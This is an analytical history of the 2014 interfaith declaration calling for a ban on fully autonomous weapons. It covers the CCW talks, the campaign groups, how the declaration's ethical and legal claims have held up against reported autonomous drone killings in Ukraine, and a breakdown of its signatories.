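# The 2014 interfaith declaration for a ban on fully autonomous weapons

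## How the declaration came about, 2013 to 2014

The Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons is a one-page appeal from religious leaders and faith-based organisations to the world's governments. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, started it with Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace network, and the two presented it at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva on 13 November 2014. PAX (2014) announced shortly beforehand that more than 70 leaders and organisations had signed, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu of South Africa. The signatories asked governments to take part in the international debate about these weapons and to work towards a ban on developing, producing and using them. Brot für die Welt, a German Protestant aid agency, also signed, and Dieterich's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a ban on fully autonomous weapons* reproduced the full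 text on the agency's website.

### The weapons, the treaty and the campaign

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons killer robots, while governments prefer the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) and have long disputed exactly what it covers. With the armed drones of 2014, one or more people still made the final decision to fire. *Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), PAX's background paper for its campaign, adds that a fully autonomous weapon's program searches for targets and picks among them, rather than simply following a set path to a set target.

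The boundary between fully autonomous weapons and existing systems is blurry. Ekelhof and Struyk counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it left "no (or very limited)" meaningful human control, so that people understood and influenced the attack too little for anyone to be responsible for it. Yet they left out Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which automatically shoot down incoming missiles and rockets with what they described as minimal human oversight, if any. The difference seems to be that such systems defend a fixed spot and often work in a structured environment. They pointed to two experimental aircraft as a sign of what was coming, the British Taranis and the American X-47B, neither of which carried weapons at the time.

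Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The specific rules are in protocols attached to the treaty, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can stop a proposal, as Ekelhof pointed out in *The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a year ahead*.

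In November 2013, 117 states parties agreed to hold talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Under the mandate, the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was to chair four days of informal expert discussion in May 2014 and report on it under his own responsibility. The mandate committed nobody to negotiations, which probably helps explain why no state objected. A ban is much harder to get through the same process, because a government that wants to keep its options open can sit through years of discussion and refuse only at the end. Ekelhof had already set out the choice between a sixth protocol to the CCW and a separate treaty that willing states would negotiate elsewhere.

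The mandate came only seven months after the public launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations whose call for a ban the declaration endorsed. Representatives of seven groups formed the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. These dates come from the launch-day press release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), and deserve more trust than those in PAX's material. The declaration dates the launch to 28 April, and Struyk and Ekelhof (2014), in *Killer Robots*, date the New York meeting to October 2011.

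PAX, then called IKV Pax Christi, had one of the nine seats on the campaign's steering committee, and Human Rights Watch provided the coordinator. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called for a moratorium in a report to the Human Rights Council. In October sixteen countries raised the issue at the General Assembly's disarmament committee. By early 2014, according to Ekelhof, the coalition had grown to 50 organisations in 23 countries.

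### PAX, Pax Christi International and the Holy See

Three bodies with Catholic connections appear in this story, and it is easy to take one for another.

PAX is Dutch and only half Catholic in origin. Its Catholic half, Pax Christi, began in France at the end of the Second World War and opened a Dutch branch in Utrecht in 1948. The other half is the Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (IKV), or Interchurch Peace Council. PAX says nine denominations formed it in 1966. In an internal paper, the Interchurch Peace Council (1972) traced its origin to a Pax Christi pamphlet urging Dutch peace work to become ecumenical. The two organisations joined forces in 2006 as IKV Pax Christi and became PAX on 29 January 2014. In its notice of the change, PAX (2014) described itself as a movement with Christian roots and links to six churches.

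The Tablet's *Peace rebranded* (2014) reported that PAX dropped "Christi" from its name because the word hindered work with non-Christian organisations. The change would have been useful to a group about to ask Islamic organisations for their signatures. However, PAX's notice does not mention killer robots, so any link between the new name and the declaration is a guess.

The Dutch Pax Christi is one of more than thirty national sections and related organisations in the Pax Christi International movement. The movement is Catholic, but the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Etienne De Jonghe, Former Secretary General, Pax Christi* (2010) describes it as autonomous from church authorities, with strong lay input and a secretariat in Brussels.

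The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a state party to the CCW and speaks there through its own delegation, so a Pax Christi signature does not commit it to anything. Tomasi addressed the CCW meeting on the Holy See's behalf on the day the declaration was launched (*Statement by H.E. Msgr Silvano M. Tomasi*, 2014).

In Vatican Radio's text of his speech to the CCW in May 2014, Archbishop Tomasi says that autonomous weapons create an "accountability vacuum that makes it impossible to hold anyone sufficiently accountable" when an attack breaks the law (*Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014). *Deadly Decisions*, which PAX had presented that February, contains the same eleven words. Although the Vatican and PAX worked separately, someone who worked on the speech had very likely read PAX's paper, unless both texts borrowed from a third.

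### Why PAX put ethics first

PAX had been publishing on autonomous weapons since May 2011, when it briefly discussed them in a report on drones. *Deadly Decisions* was its first full case for a ban. Merel Ekelhof, a law student and intern at PAX, wrote it with Miriam Struyk, who ran the organisation's disarmament work. In an article from that winter, they gave the working title of *Deadly Decisions* as "Outsourcing Morality".

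The paper sets out eight objections. PAX argued that killing without a human decision is wrong in itself and that leaders who risk no soldiers will go to war more easily. It said that machines cannot tell fighters from civilians (the rule of distinction) or weigh civilian harm against military gain (proportionality), and that nobody would be accountable for unlawful killings. It also warned that secret operations would become easier to run and deny, that people living under the weapons would come to fear and hate those who sent them, and that cheap copies would spread to other states and armed groups. PAX recommended a treaty banning the weapons, a moratorium until governments agreed on one, and national policies that helped clarify what "meaningful human control" means.

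Most of the eight are predictions that could prove wrong. Ekelhof and Struyk acknowledged this in a footnote about the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had speculated that machines might match humans at discrimination within 20 years. They also wrote that machines could not "currently" apply the rule of distinction, but Struyk left out "currently" when summarising the paper in Geneva in May.

PAX put the ethical objection first because it does not depend on how good the software gets. Ekelhof and Struyk took this point from Heyns. Even if the machines obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is wrong to let them decide whom to kill. If it is, technical competence cannot make up for that.

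Ekelhof and Struyk's own argument that it is wrong is uneven. Part of it relies on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that holds weapons not covered by any treaty to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". They cited a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which most American respondents opposed autonomous weapons, and concluded that using a weapon the public so strongly rejects should count as a violation of international law. One survey in one country is weak support for that conclusion, and public disapproval alone does not usually make something illegal.

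They gave a better answer to the claim that robots would behave more humanely because they feel no panic or thirst for revenge. They replied that a commander seeking revenge can use a robot as easily as any other weapon, and that emotion also leads some soldiers to refuse orders. They gave the example of Syria, where soldiers had deserted when the state ordered them to kill civilians.

Struyk took this case to the first CCW expert meeting on 15 May 2014, at a side event, a briefing that organisations hold alongside the official sessions. In *Side event Killer Robots at CCW*, Struyk (2014) told delegates that PAX saw the issue as primarily ethical, even more so than with other weapons. Her central concern was human dignity, including that of the soldiers and civilians in whose name the machines would fight. She argued that nobody should develop the weapons even if they could comply with the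 law of war, which she thought would never happen. She cited the writer Michael Ignatieff's warning against assuming that legal cover is also moral cover.

In her talk, Struyk appealed to what "all of us instinctively feel" about the difference between humans and robots, and to Kant's idea that humans can set ends for themselves. The talk offers little to persuade anyone who does not share that feeling. She also mentioned soldiers who disliked the technology, but said she had done no research on how many there were.

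But once the main question is whether a person may hand over the decision to kill, engineers and lawyers have no special claim to answer it, and it makes sense to ask bishops and imams. Struyk turned to religion next, saying that PAX had "recently initiated" an interfaith letter and had already heard positive reactions from Tutu and other bishops, from Quakers and from Islamic groups. She added that religion had no monopoly on ethics. She also described the weapons as an affront to human dignity and the sacredness of life, and the declaration uses nearly the same words.

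### Earlier bans and earlier appeals

The campaigners had one good example of governments banning a weapon before anyone used it in war. In 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people. The campaign's launch release described this as a pre-emptive prohibition and credited Human Rights Watch with leading the effort. Tomasi cited it as a model in May 2014. The protocol also shows that a forum bound by consensus can produce such a ban.

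The declaration does not mention this precedent. It states that other weapons "were only banned after their use" had done grave humanitarian damage, and Struyk made a similar contrast with landmines and cluster munitions in PAX's November announcement. The declaration's claim makes the chance to act early sound unique, but it is wrong. Omitting the precedent also leaves out the best answer to a diplomat who doubts that governments ever ban weapons in advance.

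The closest model for religious leaders acting together on a weapon was the *Letter from Faith Leaders Calling for Ban on Cluster Munitions* (Tutu, Schönborn and colleagues, 2008). On 17 April 2008, the letter asked governments to end the production, transfer, stockpiling and use of cluster bombs. Tutu was listed first among roughly 120 signatories, most of them Christian, with Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Jain, Buddhist and Taoist signatories as well. Pax Christi's secretary general and two co-presidents signed, as did the bishops who headed its Dutch, French and Philippine sections.

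The declaration mentions that religious leaders had earlier acted against cluster munitions and landmines. Circumstances were much easier in 2008, when the signatories could speak for people already maimed by cluster bombs and a treaty conference was due to open in Dublin a month later. PAX was now asking for signatures against a weapon that had no victims yet, and no negotiations were scheduled.

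In November 2013, at its assembly in Busan, South Korea, the World Council of Churches (WCC), a worldwide fellowship of mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, recommended that governments declare support for a pre-emptive ban. The recommendation covers "drones and other robotic weapons systems" that select and strike targets without human intervention, but not ordinary remote-controlled drones. Mines Action Canada, which sat on the steering committee with PAX, described the declaration as building on this recommendation. Struyk quoted the recommendation in Geneva as one of several supportive religious statements, without calling it the origin of the letter. It may have prompted PAX to act, or PAX may only have cited it as support.

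### Dating the declaration

PAX's web page inviting religious leaders to sign, *Interfaith declaration* (2014), is dated 1 February 2014. That is more than nine months before the public launch, and there are reasons to doubt the date.

The dates on PAX's website are unreliable. The page for the background paper, PAX's *Deadly Decisions* (2014), is dated 29 November 2014, yet PAX's *Stop killer robots while we still can* announced that paper's presentation in London for 26 February, and Struyk had copies with her in Geneva in May. The page's date is therefore wrong, perhaps because the site was moved or rebuilt. The sign-up page could also be misdated. Its date, 1 February, was not applied to the whole site at once, because PAX's page for its animated film on killer robots is dated 3 March 2014. Still, 1 February was a Saturday, three days after the change of name, and people tend to enter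 the first of the month when they remember only the month. The post about the London presentation also directs readers to a video, the report and the campaign's website, but does not mention an appeal to religious leaders.

A February start is still plausible. The phrase "recently initiated", used in mid-May, fits a start in February or March quite well, and PAX would have needed some weeks to collect the reactions that Struyk described. However, no archived copy of the page from February has been found, and the earliest firm date for the letter is 15 May 2014.

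The declaration was launched on 13 November 2014. PAX had announced the date in advance, and Struyk (2014), in *Religious leaders are calling for a ban on killer robots*, wrote the following week that the declaration had been presented at a CCW side event. PAX had spent the preceding months gathering signatures, and it had a practical reason to present them in Geneva that week. The CCW's members were to decide on 13 and 14 November whether the talks would continue in 2015, and PAX wanted a stronger mandate than the one they had agreed the year before.

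## What the declaration argues, and how its claims have held up

The declaration is fewer than 600 words long. In the text that Dieterich reproduced, the drafters begin with a moral principle, object to the weapons on practical and legal grounds, and end by asking governments for a ban. Very little of it is religious. It does not mention God, cite scripture or name any tradition. Apart from references to the signatories themselves, "the sacredness of life" is the only phrase that would seem out of place in a secular campaign's leaflet. This probably made it easier for people of different faiths to sign, but it also meant that religious leaders endorsed predictions about software and a claim about criminal law, subjects on which they had no particular authority.

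PAX had put its ethical objection first because better software could not resolve it. The declaration does not separate its principles from its predictions about what machines can do, and the predictions have become outdated faster.

### Dignity and the sacredness of life

The declaration makes its moral claim in two sentences. It states that "a decision with such grave consequences should never be made by a machine" and that robotic warfare is an affront to human dignity and the sacredness of life, but it gives no reasons. José Henríquez, secretary general of Pax Christi International, offered some when he presented the declaration in Geneva. In the parts of his speech that Struyk published, he said that Christians hold human life sacred and base their moral vision of society on the dignity of the person. He said that Buddhists are devoted to being harmless and treat non-harming as an absolute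 principle where killing is concerned, and that Islam holds all forms of life sacred and gives human life a special place.

It is hard to use these reasons against autonomous weapons in particular. An absolute rule against killing forbids killing with a rifle as much as with a robot, and Christians and Muslims who accept some wars already accept that soldiers may take sacred lives. Henríquez gave a more specific reason when he described a dehumanising trend in which software kills people as "mere objects" and war comes to resemble a game. He also objected to killing from a distance, but that applies equally to drones with human pilots. In PAX's launch announcement he made a simpler point, that the question is what people want to use technology for, not what it can do.

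*Deadly Decisions* had treated delegating the decision to kill as the real wrong, and others have tried to explain why it is wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that a machine cannot respect the dignity of the people it kills because it understands neither the value of a life nor its loss. An obvious objection is that an artillery shell understands nothing either, but a defender of the declaration can answer that a person chose the shell's target. Landmines are a harder case for the defender, because a mine kills whoever steps on it without anyone choosing the victim. But most governments have banned anti-personnel mines, so the comparison may well support the declaration.

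Engelhardt and Kessler (2024), in *The ethical debate about the use of autonomous weapon systems*, found it difficult to find a clear logic in the dignity argument, partly because, they noted, nobody has criteria for a dignified killing in war.

Much of the disagreement is about how specific a human decision has to be. Independent Catholic News' *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* quotes a US Defense Department paper of March 2026, according to which human judgment over lethal force requires a broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. On that view, an officer who sends a machine to a chosen area at a chosen time has made the decision to kill, while on the signatories' view the officer has decided only that somebody may die, and the machine selects who. The Catholic Herald (2025) reported that the Holy See has since made a similar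 distinction between a machine's "choice" and a human "decision". There does seem to be a moral difference here, though gunners who shell a map square also don't choose who will die.

### Distinction and the first reported killings

The drafters wrote in 2014 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". Even then, whether this was true depended on the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons in almost the same words as the declaration, and it counted some existing weapons as autonomous. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), these mostly operated autonomously for short periods, against limited types of target, with a person watching in real time. The drafters were right if they meant machines that roam a battlefield and pick out people.

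Two reports from the war in Ukraine suggest that such machines now exist. The first, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026), described a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, said his quadcopters flew to the front, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones had no video feed or other link, so nobody watched the attacks.

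InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The killings are therefore inferred from the bodies, and the account comes from the man who makes the drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed in August. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

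There is better evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times about the attack. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and a small Nvidia computer, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could look at the terrain images that kept the drone on course. They also examined the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that the drone itself picks the exact target, such as a propane tank, near the end of the flight.

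The investigators belong to one side in the war. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article does not show the drone that killed the three civilians.

Neither case really tests the declaration's prediction that autonomous weapons "will be unable to distinguish properly between combatants and civilians". The 2024 drones did not try to distinguish between them. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station and that its wreckage killed the three people. That looks like a steering failure rather than a recognition failure. People decided to attack the petrol station, which was in a city, and a petrol station is normally a civilian object.

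The Red Cross was more cautious in 2015, saying it had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war except in the narrowest scenarios and the simplest environments. AI has since become far better at interpreting images, so the declaration's unqualified "will be unable" is a riskier prediction now than in 2014. However, a cheap computer on a drone cannot run software nearly as capable as the best available.

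Proportionality is harder for a machine to assess than distinction, because there is no object to recognise. Human Rights Watch quotes the US Air Force as calling proportionality "an inherently subjective determination". Nothing in the reports suggests that either drone could attempt such an assessment.

The drafters also wrote that the weapons would inevitably kill civilians at some point. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the weapons now have, but so has nearly every weapon that armies use in cities. Testing the claim that the risk to civilians "will increase" requires a comparison with human pilots, and so far there isn't one. InternetUA notes that it is unclear how well the 2024 drones chose targets compared with pilots.

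Full autonomy is also still rare. As of August 2026, both armies used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza. Ukraine was testing in Russian-held Crimea drones that select their own targets, with no reported deaths.

### Who would answer for a bus

The drafters first wrote that when a civilian dies "it seems that no one can be held accountable". Three sentences later, they stated without qualification that the programmer, the manufacturer and the military commander "cannot be held legally responsible". *Mind the Gap*, published in April 2015, five months after the declaration's launch, is the most thorough attempt to support that claim, but its conclusions are weaker than the declaration's.

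Suppose an army sends a weapon to search a district for military vehicles, and it destroys a bus full of civilians.

An operator who launched the weapon to kill civilians has committed a war crime, just as with any other weapon. An operator who honestly expected it to find tanks probably has not, because he neither ordered nor foresaw an attack on a bus. Human Rights Watch concluded that if the operator knew that buses used the road and that the software made mistakes, liability would depend on whether launching the weapon amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. Oddly, it may therefore be easier to hold users of crude weapons liable than users of reliable ones, since anyone who releases a drone knowing that it will kill everything it sees can hardly call a dead passenger unforeseeable.

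Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or had reason to know of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch found several obstacles to applying this doctrine to autonomous weapons. A robot cannot form a criminal intention, so strictly speaking there is no crime by a subordinate. The commander may have had no warning, and may have been unable to stop a machine that acts in an instant or has lost its radio link. Punishing the machine would be pointless. If a machine has already hit a bus, the commander has had a warning, and a second such strike is harder to excuse. But it is unclear whether one machine's error counts as a warning about every machine with the same software.

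Part of this difficulty comes from treating the robot as a kind of soldier. If it is a weapon instead, the question is whether the person who used it is responsible. Human Rights Watch responded to that view by arguing that the user would still rarely have foreseen the attack.

The families could try to sue the maker. *Mind the Gap* mostly examines American law, on the reasoning that victims who fail in a system so friendly to lawsuits are unlikely to do better elsewhere. The closest precedent arose after the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. US courts rejected the passengers' heirs' suit against the government, and also gave the maker of the air-defence weapon immunity because the case arose from combat.

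Even without that immunity, the families would have to prove a defect. A destroyed bus does not prove one, because the law of war allows some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target, and the machine may have worked as its designers intended. A no-fault fund could pay the families without that proof, but it would not hold anyone responsible.

The drafters left the state off their list, though it is the easiest party to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch accepted that responsibility for an unlawful attack "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state". But holding the state responsible may not help the families much, and it would not send any individual to prison. Governments generally have immunity from private lawsuits over their choice of weapons and their conduct in combat, so the families would probably need their own government to take up the claim.

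The declaration's absolute "cannot" is therefore wrong as a statement of law. Human Rights Watch told the CCW on 13 April 2015 that there were "significant hurdles" and that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel "could all escape liability". The signatories could have made this weaker claim, which is still serious because people who develop or use a weapon have little reason to be careful if the legal system usually lets them escape punishment.

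Governments have since agreed that humans must remain responsible for the use of weapons. In 2019 CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles, which the Alliance for Multilateralism, a grouping of states, attached to its own declaration. One is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another calls for a responsible chain of human command. The interfaith declaration's signatories would have agreed with both. But the principles are not a treaty, and a government can endorse them without having an offence under which to charge anyone. They also do not settle whether the operator, the commander or someone else answers for the bus.

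In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz applies this problem to the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. He points out that the operators chose a category of target rather than a victim, and that once jamming cuts off a drone, only what people did before the launch can be held against them. He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He also reports the opposing position, that whoever deploys a weapon is already responsible for the results, including for the precautions taken beforehand. That position seems adequate for the drone that hit the wall, because shells and piloted drones go astray too, and a court could ask whether the attack on the petrol station was lawful in the first place. His argument is stronger for the bus, where the machine reaches its target but the target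 is wrong.

### Going to war, and sparing lives

The signatories' last objection was that autonomous weapons will make it easier for leaders to go to war, because they shift the risk away from a country's own soldiers. That reduced risk is also the weapons' main attraction. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who built Ukraine's "Army of Drones", has launched an "Army of Robots" to put machines in the deadliest battlefield roles. An invaded country seems to do nothing wrong by reducing its own losses in this way.

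The objection is stronger when a government is deciding whether to start a war. The war in Ukraine is no evidence either way, because it began before either army tested these drones. Pope Leo's 2026 encyclical makes a similar claim, that AI lowers "the threshold for resorting to violence", in a passage the US bishops' conference has quoted. But an army that fights with remote-controlled machines also risks few of its own people. Autonomy mostly adds the ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams the signal.

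The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that autonomous weapons could spare civilians as well as soldiers, and that using them might even become a duty. As Engelhardt and Kessler summarise him, he thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even with training, to keep to the laws of war amid the horrors of battle. A machine would only have to behave better than they do. If he is right, following the dignity argument would mean that frightened or vengeful soldiers kill some civilians whom a machine would have spared.

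Engelhardt spent decades developing missile and air-defence systems for a German company. He and Kessler make this argument in theological terms. They draw on Luther and Calvin to support Arkin's pessimism, arguing that sin runs so deep in human nature that soldiers will keep committing atrocities. They rank life above dignity because, they argue, life is the first good God gives and death ends a person's chance to come to faith. They conclude that a ban is premature until someone scientifically refutes Arkin.

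However, if human beings are that sinful, so are the people who program the machines and choose where to send them. Ekelhof and Struyk had already pointed out that a vengeful commander can use a robot too. The argument about faith also applies to enemy soldiers, whom an accurate machine would kill very efficiently. Engelhardt and Kessler also put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Arkin made a prediction about machines, and someone who ranks life highest could equally ask him to prove it before armies use them. On responsibility, Engelhardt and Kessler agree with the signatories. They hold that God made human beings answerable for what they do, that no robot will stand at the Last Judgment, and that responsibility stays with the people who decide how to use the weapon.

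Some defenders of the weapons would limit them to places without civilians. Human Rights Watch answered by citing cluster munitions, whose supporters had argued that armies could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. Even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. This may be the best reply, because it does not depend on guessing how good the machines will become.

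### The nuclear comparison and the request

The drafters compared autonomous weapons to nuclear ones in a single sentence, writing that they, like nuclear weapons, "will be a weapon we will wish we had prevented". They did not explain the comparison, but it must be about regret, since no autonomous weapon flown so far has had the destructive power of a nuclear one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by monitoring uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them, and inspectors would have nothing comparable to monitor for autonomous weapons. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it is available through resale markets although it is not on sale in Russia.

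The declaration closes by asking governments to join the debate and work towards a ban on development, production and use. A government could join the debate by sending a diplomat to Geneva, without ever accepting a ban. The declaration names no treaty or deadline, and it omits the moratorium that PAX had recommended in *Deadly Decisions*. It also leaves out transfers and stockpiling, which the 2008 letter on cluster bombs had asked governments to end. There were no stockpiles of autonomous weapons in 2014, but leaving out transfers meant that the signatories did not ask governments to stop selling them.

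The declaration calls for an end to the development of fully autonomous weapons. This is probably the hardest part of the ban to enforce, because much of the software that can recognise a target such as a fuel tank also has civilian uses.

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the declaration, although PAX used it constantly elsewhere. Human Rights Watch argued in April 2015 that anyone who requires such control already favours a ban, whether they realise it or not. Later religious appeals made the phrase central. The Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2023) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and for regulation of weapons with limited autonomy.

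## Who signed, and how the names were gathered, 2014 to 2015

Pax Christi International collected signatures from religious leaders while PAX, its Dutch affiliate, coordinated the initiative, according to *Campaign Delegation* (2014), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list of the people it was sending to Geneva that November. PAX knew the subject, and Pax Christi International had contacts through its network of more than 115 national organisations and local peace groups.

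People could also sign without knowing anyone in that network. PAX invited "religious leaders, faith groups and faith-based organizations" to add their names on its website and did not define who counted as a leader.

Other organisations passed the request on. Mines Action Canada called on all Canadian religious leaders and faith groups to sign, posted the text in English and French, and directed everyone else to its own petition, "Keep Killer Robots Fiction". By May 2015 the identifiably Canadian signatories were a priest in Toronto, the Catholic agency Development and Peace, and the Canadian Quakers' service committee. Any of them could just as easily have heard of the declaration through Catholic or Quaker channels as from Mines Action Canada. Dieterich, at Brot für die Welt, offered the text in English, French and Spanish, with PAX's background paper.

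The World Council of Churches had far more reach. It published an appeal on 2 April 2015, according to the Japanese news site Christian Today, which covered it three days later. With the next Geneva talks opening on 13 April, it asked national and local religious leaders to sign. Jonathan Frerichs, who handled its disarmament work, said that the first fully autonomous weapons would probably be deployed in the near future but that "collective action can stop these weapons now".

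People from the council had already started signing. The appeal mentions signatories from the council's Commission of the Churches on International Affairs, from Jordan, Nigeria, Finland, Indonesia, Russia, the United States and Tahiti. In PAX's list, eleven consecutive names come from nine countries and territories as far apart as Poland, Malaysia and the Solomon Islands, including the only signatory from Russia and the only one from French Polynesia. These eleven people probably signed together at a meeting, perhaps one of the commission's. The commission also signed as a body, through its director, Peter Prove, but the council as a whole did not.

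### What the totals count

Two descriptions of the signatories circulated in November 2014. PAX counted more than 70 "religious leaders, representatives and faith based organisations". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Substantive Talks on Killer Robots Must Continue* (2014) changed this to more than 70 "faith leaders". The campaign's coordinator used the same phrase when addressing delegates, in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW* (2014). Both figures must come from the same list, which PAX kept, so PAX's wording is more reliable. The number of individual leaders in November may have been well below 70.

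The fullest record is PAX's signatory list of 12 May 2015, which has 108 entries for people and 30 for organisations. Duleep de Chickera, a former Anglican bishop in Sri Lanka, appears twice in a row under two versions of his name, so the number of people is 107. One of the organisational entries stands for 17 national sections of Pax Christi, whose names PAX did not list. Counting each section separately gives 46 organisations and 153 signatories in total, or 137 signatories if the sections count as one.

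Either way, the list had grown a great deal in six months, as Henríquez had said it would. The exact growth cannot be calculated without knowing how PAX counted the Pax Christi sections in November.

PAX noted at the end of the list that the call was still open, and named a staff member, Daan Kayser, as the contact for anyone who wanted to sign. No later list has been found. In October 2015 Wareham (2015) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that faith leaders were among those backing a ban, but gave no number.

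Sorted by the church, order or religion that PAX gave with each name, the 107 people divide as follows.

| Tradition | People |
|---|---|
| Catholic | 46 |
| Methodist | 8 |
| Presbyterian and Reformed | 8 |
| Baptist, Brethren and Quaker | 8 |
| Lutheran | 7 |
| Anglican | 6 |
| Orthodox | 2 |
| Other Christian churches and church bodies | 12 |
| Affiliation unclear | 5 |
| Unitarian Universalist | 2 |
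| Buddhist, Jewish and Muslim | 3 (one each) |

A few of these placements are judgment calls. The five unclear cases include a theologian at an American seminary and a "Sister Arlene van Zyl" in Mexico, who may well be a Catholic nun.

Thirty-three of the 107 were in Europe, including ten in Rome, and 26 were in the United States or Canada. Africa and Asia had eleven each, the Pacific ten, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, and the Middle East six. Two entries give no location.

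Signatures from countries building the weapons mattered more than others, because a ban would mean little without those states. Human Rights Watch's *UN Killer Robot Talks Go Forward Slowly* (2014) names six states as advanced in autonomous weaponry: the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. About 25 of the signatories were American, two were British, and Russia and South Korea had one each. The only signatory from China was the head of a Catholic missionary society in Hong Kong. Several leaders of Christian churches in Jerusalem signed, but no Israeli rabbi did. New Zealand had five signatories, more than Britain, Russia and South Korea together. The distribution most likely reflects where people in the network were asking for signatures.

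The signatories also varied widely in rank. Twenty-eight were bishops, archbishops, patriarchs or the equivalent, and at least nine of those had retired. Others were local pastors, and a handful had no stated office, such as Janice Crist, a member of the Church of the Brethren in the small American town of Quinter. PAX's heading for this part of the list, "religious leaders & representatives", was broad enough to cover them, but the campaign's term, "faith leaders", was not.

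### The Catholic network

Twelve of the 46 Catholic signatories held or had held a post in Pax Christi. They include the bishops then serving as presidents of its British, Irish, Italian and French sections, both co-presidents of the international movement (Bishop Kevin Dowling of South Africa and Marie Dennis), and two of its former presidents. Another of the twelve, Paul Lansu, was a policy officer at Pax Christi International, which was collecting the signatures. Nine of the 15 Catholic bishops on the list had such a connection to Pax Christi.

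Pax Christi International, its 17 sections and PAX account for 19 of the 46 organisations that signed, or 18 if PAX is also one of the sections. About a fifth of all 153 signatures came from the movement that had organised the appeal. Those signatures are genuine, since a bishop who agrees to lead a peace movement presumably cares about weapons, but they are poor evidence that the declaration persuaded anyone new.

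The signatures from religious orders are better evidence. The heads of eight international orders signed, including those of the Redemptorists, the Marist Brothers, the Vincentians and the Salesian Sisters. Sister Carmen Sammut, president of the International Union of Superiors General, an umbrella body for the leaders of women's orders, also signed. These leaders run schools, hospitals and missions in many countries, and nothing in their entries ties them to Pax Christi.

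Even here, the names tend to come in groups from the same organization. Two other members of Sammut's order signed from Rome. Maryknoll, a Catholic missionary movement from the United States, accounts for five signatures, four from sisters on the same leadership team and one from its Office for Global Concerns.

The most senior Catholics to sign were the patriarchs Fouad Twal of Jerusalem and Louis Raphael Sako of the Chaldean Church in Iraq. No cardinal or Vatican official signed. Sako led a church in a country at war, which gave his signature some weight on the protection of civilians.

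Tony D'Costa, general secretary of Pax Christi Ireland, is not on the list under his own name, but he was in the campaign's delegation in November 2014. On a later visit, he tried to explain why Catholics should be at the Geneva talks. The National Catholic Register's *Killer Robots? They're a Real Issue* places his explanation at a November meeting that scheduled further talks for April 2016. That fits the meeting that Reaching Critical Will's *November 2015 E-News* (2015) lists for 12 and 13 November 2015. Human Rights Watch reported that a year earlier, governments had scheduled their next talks for April 2015.

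D'Costa said Catholics obviously had to be present, "to translate the hope and the values of the Gospel into reality". He called humane killing a contradiction in terms, because the Gospel teaches people to love one another. This is an argument against war and, like Henríquez's appeal to the sacredness of life, gives little reason to single out autonomous weapons.

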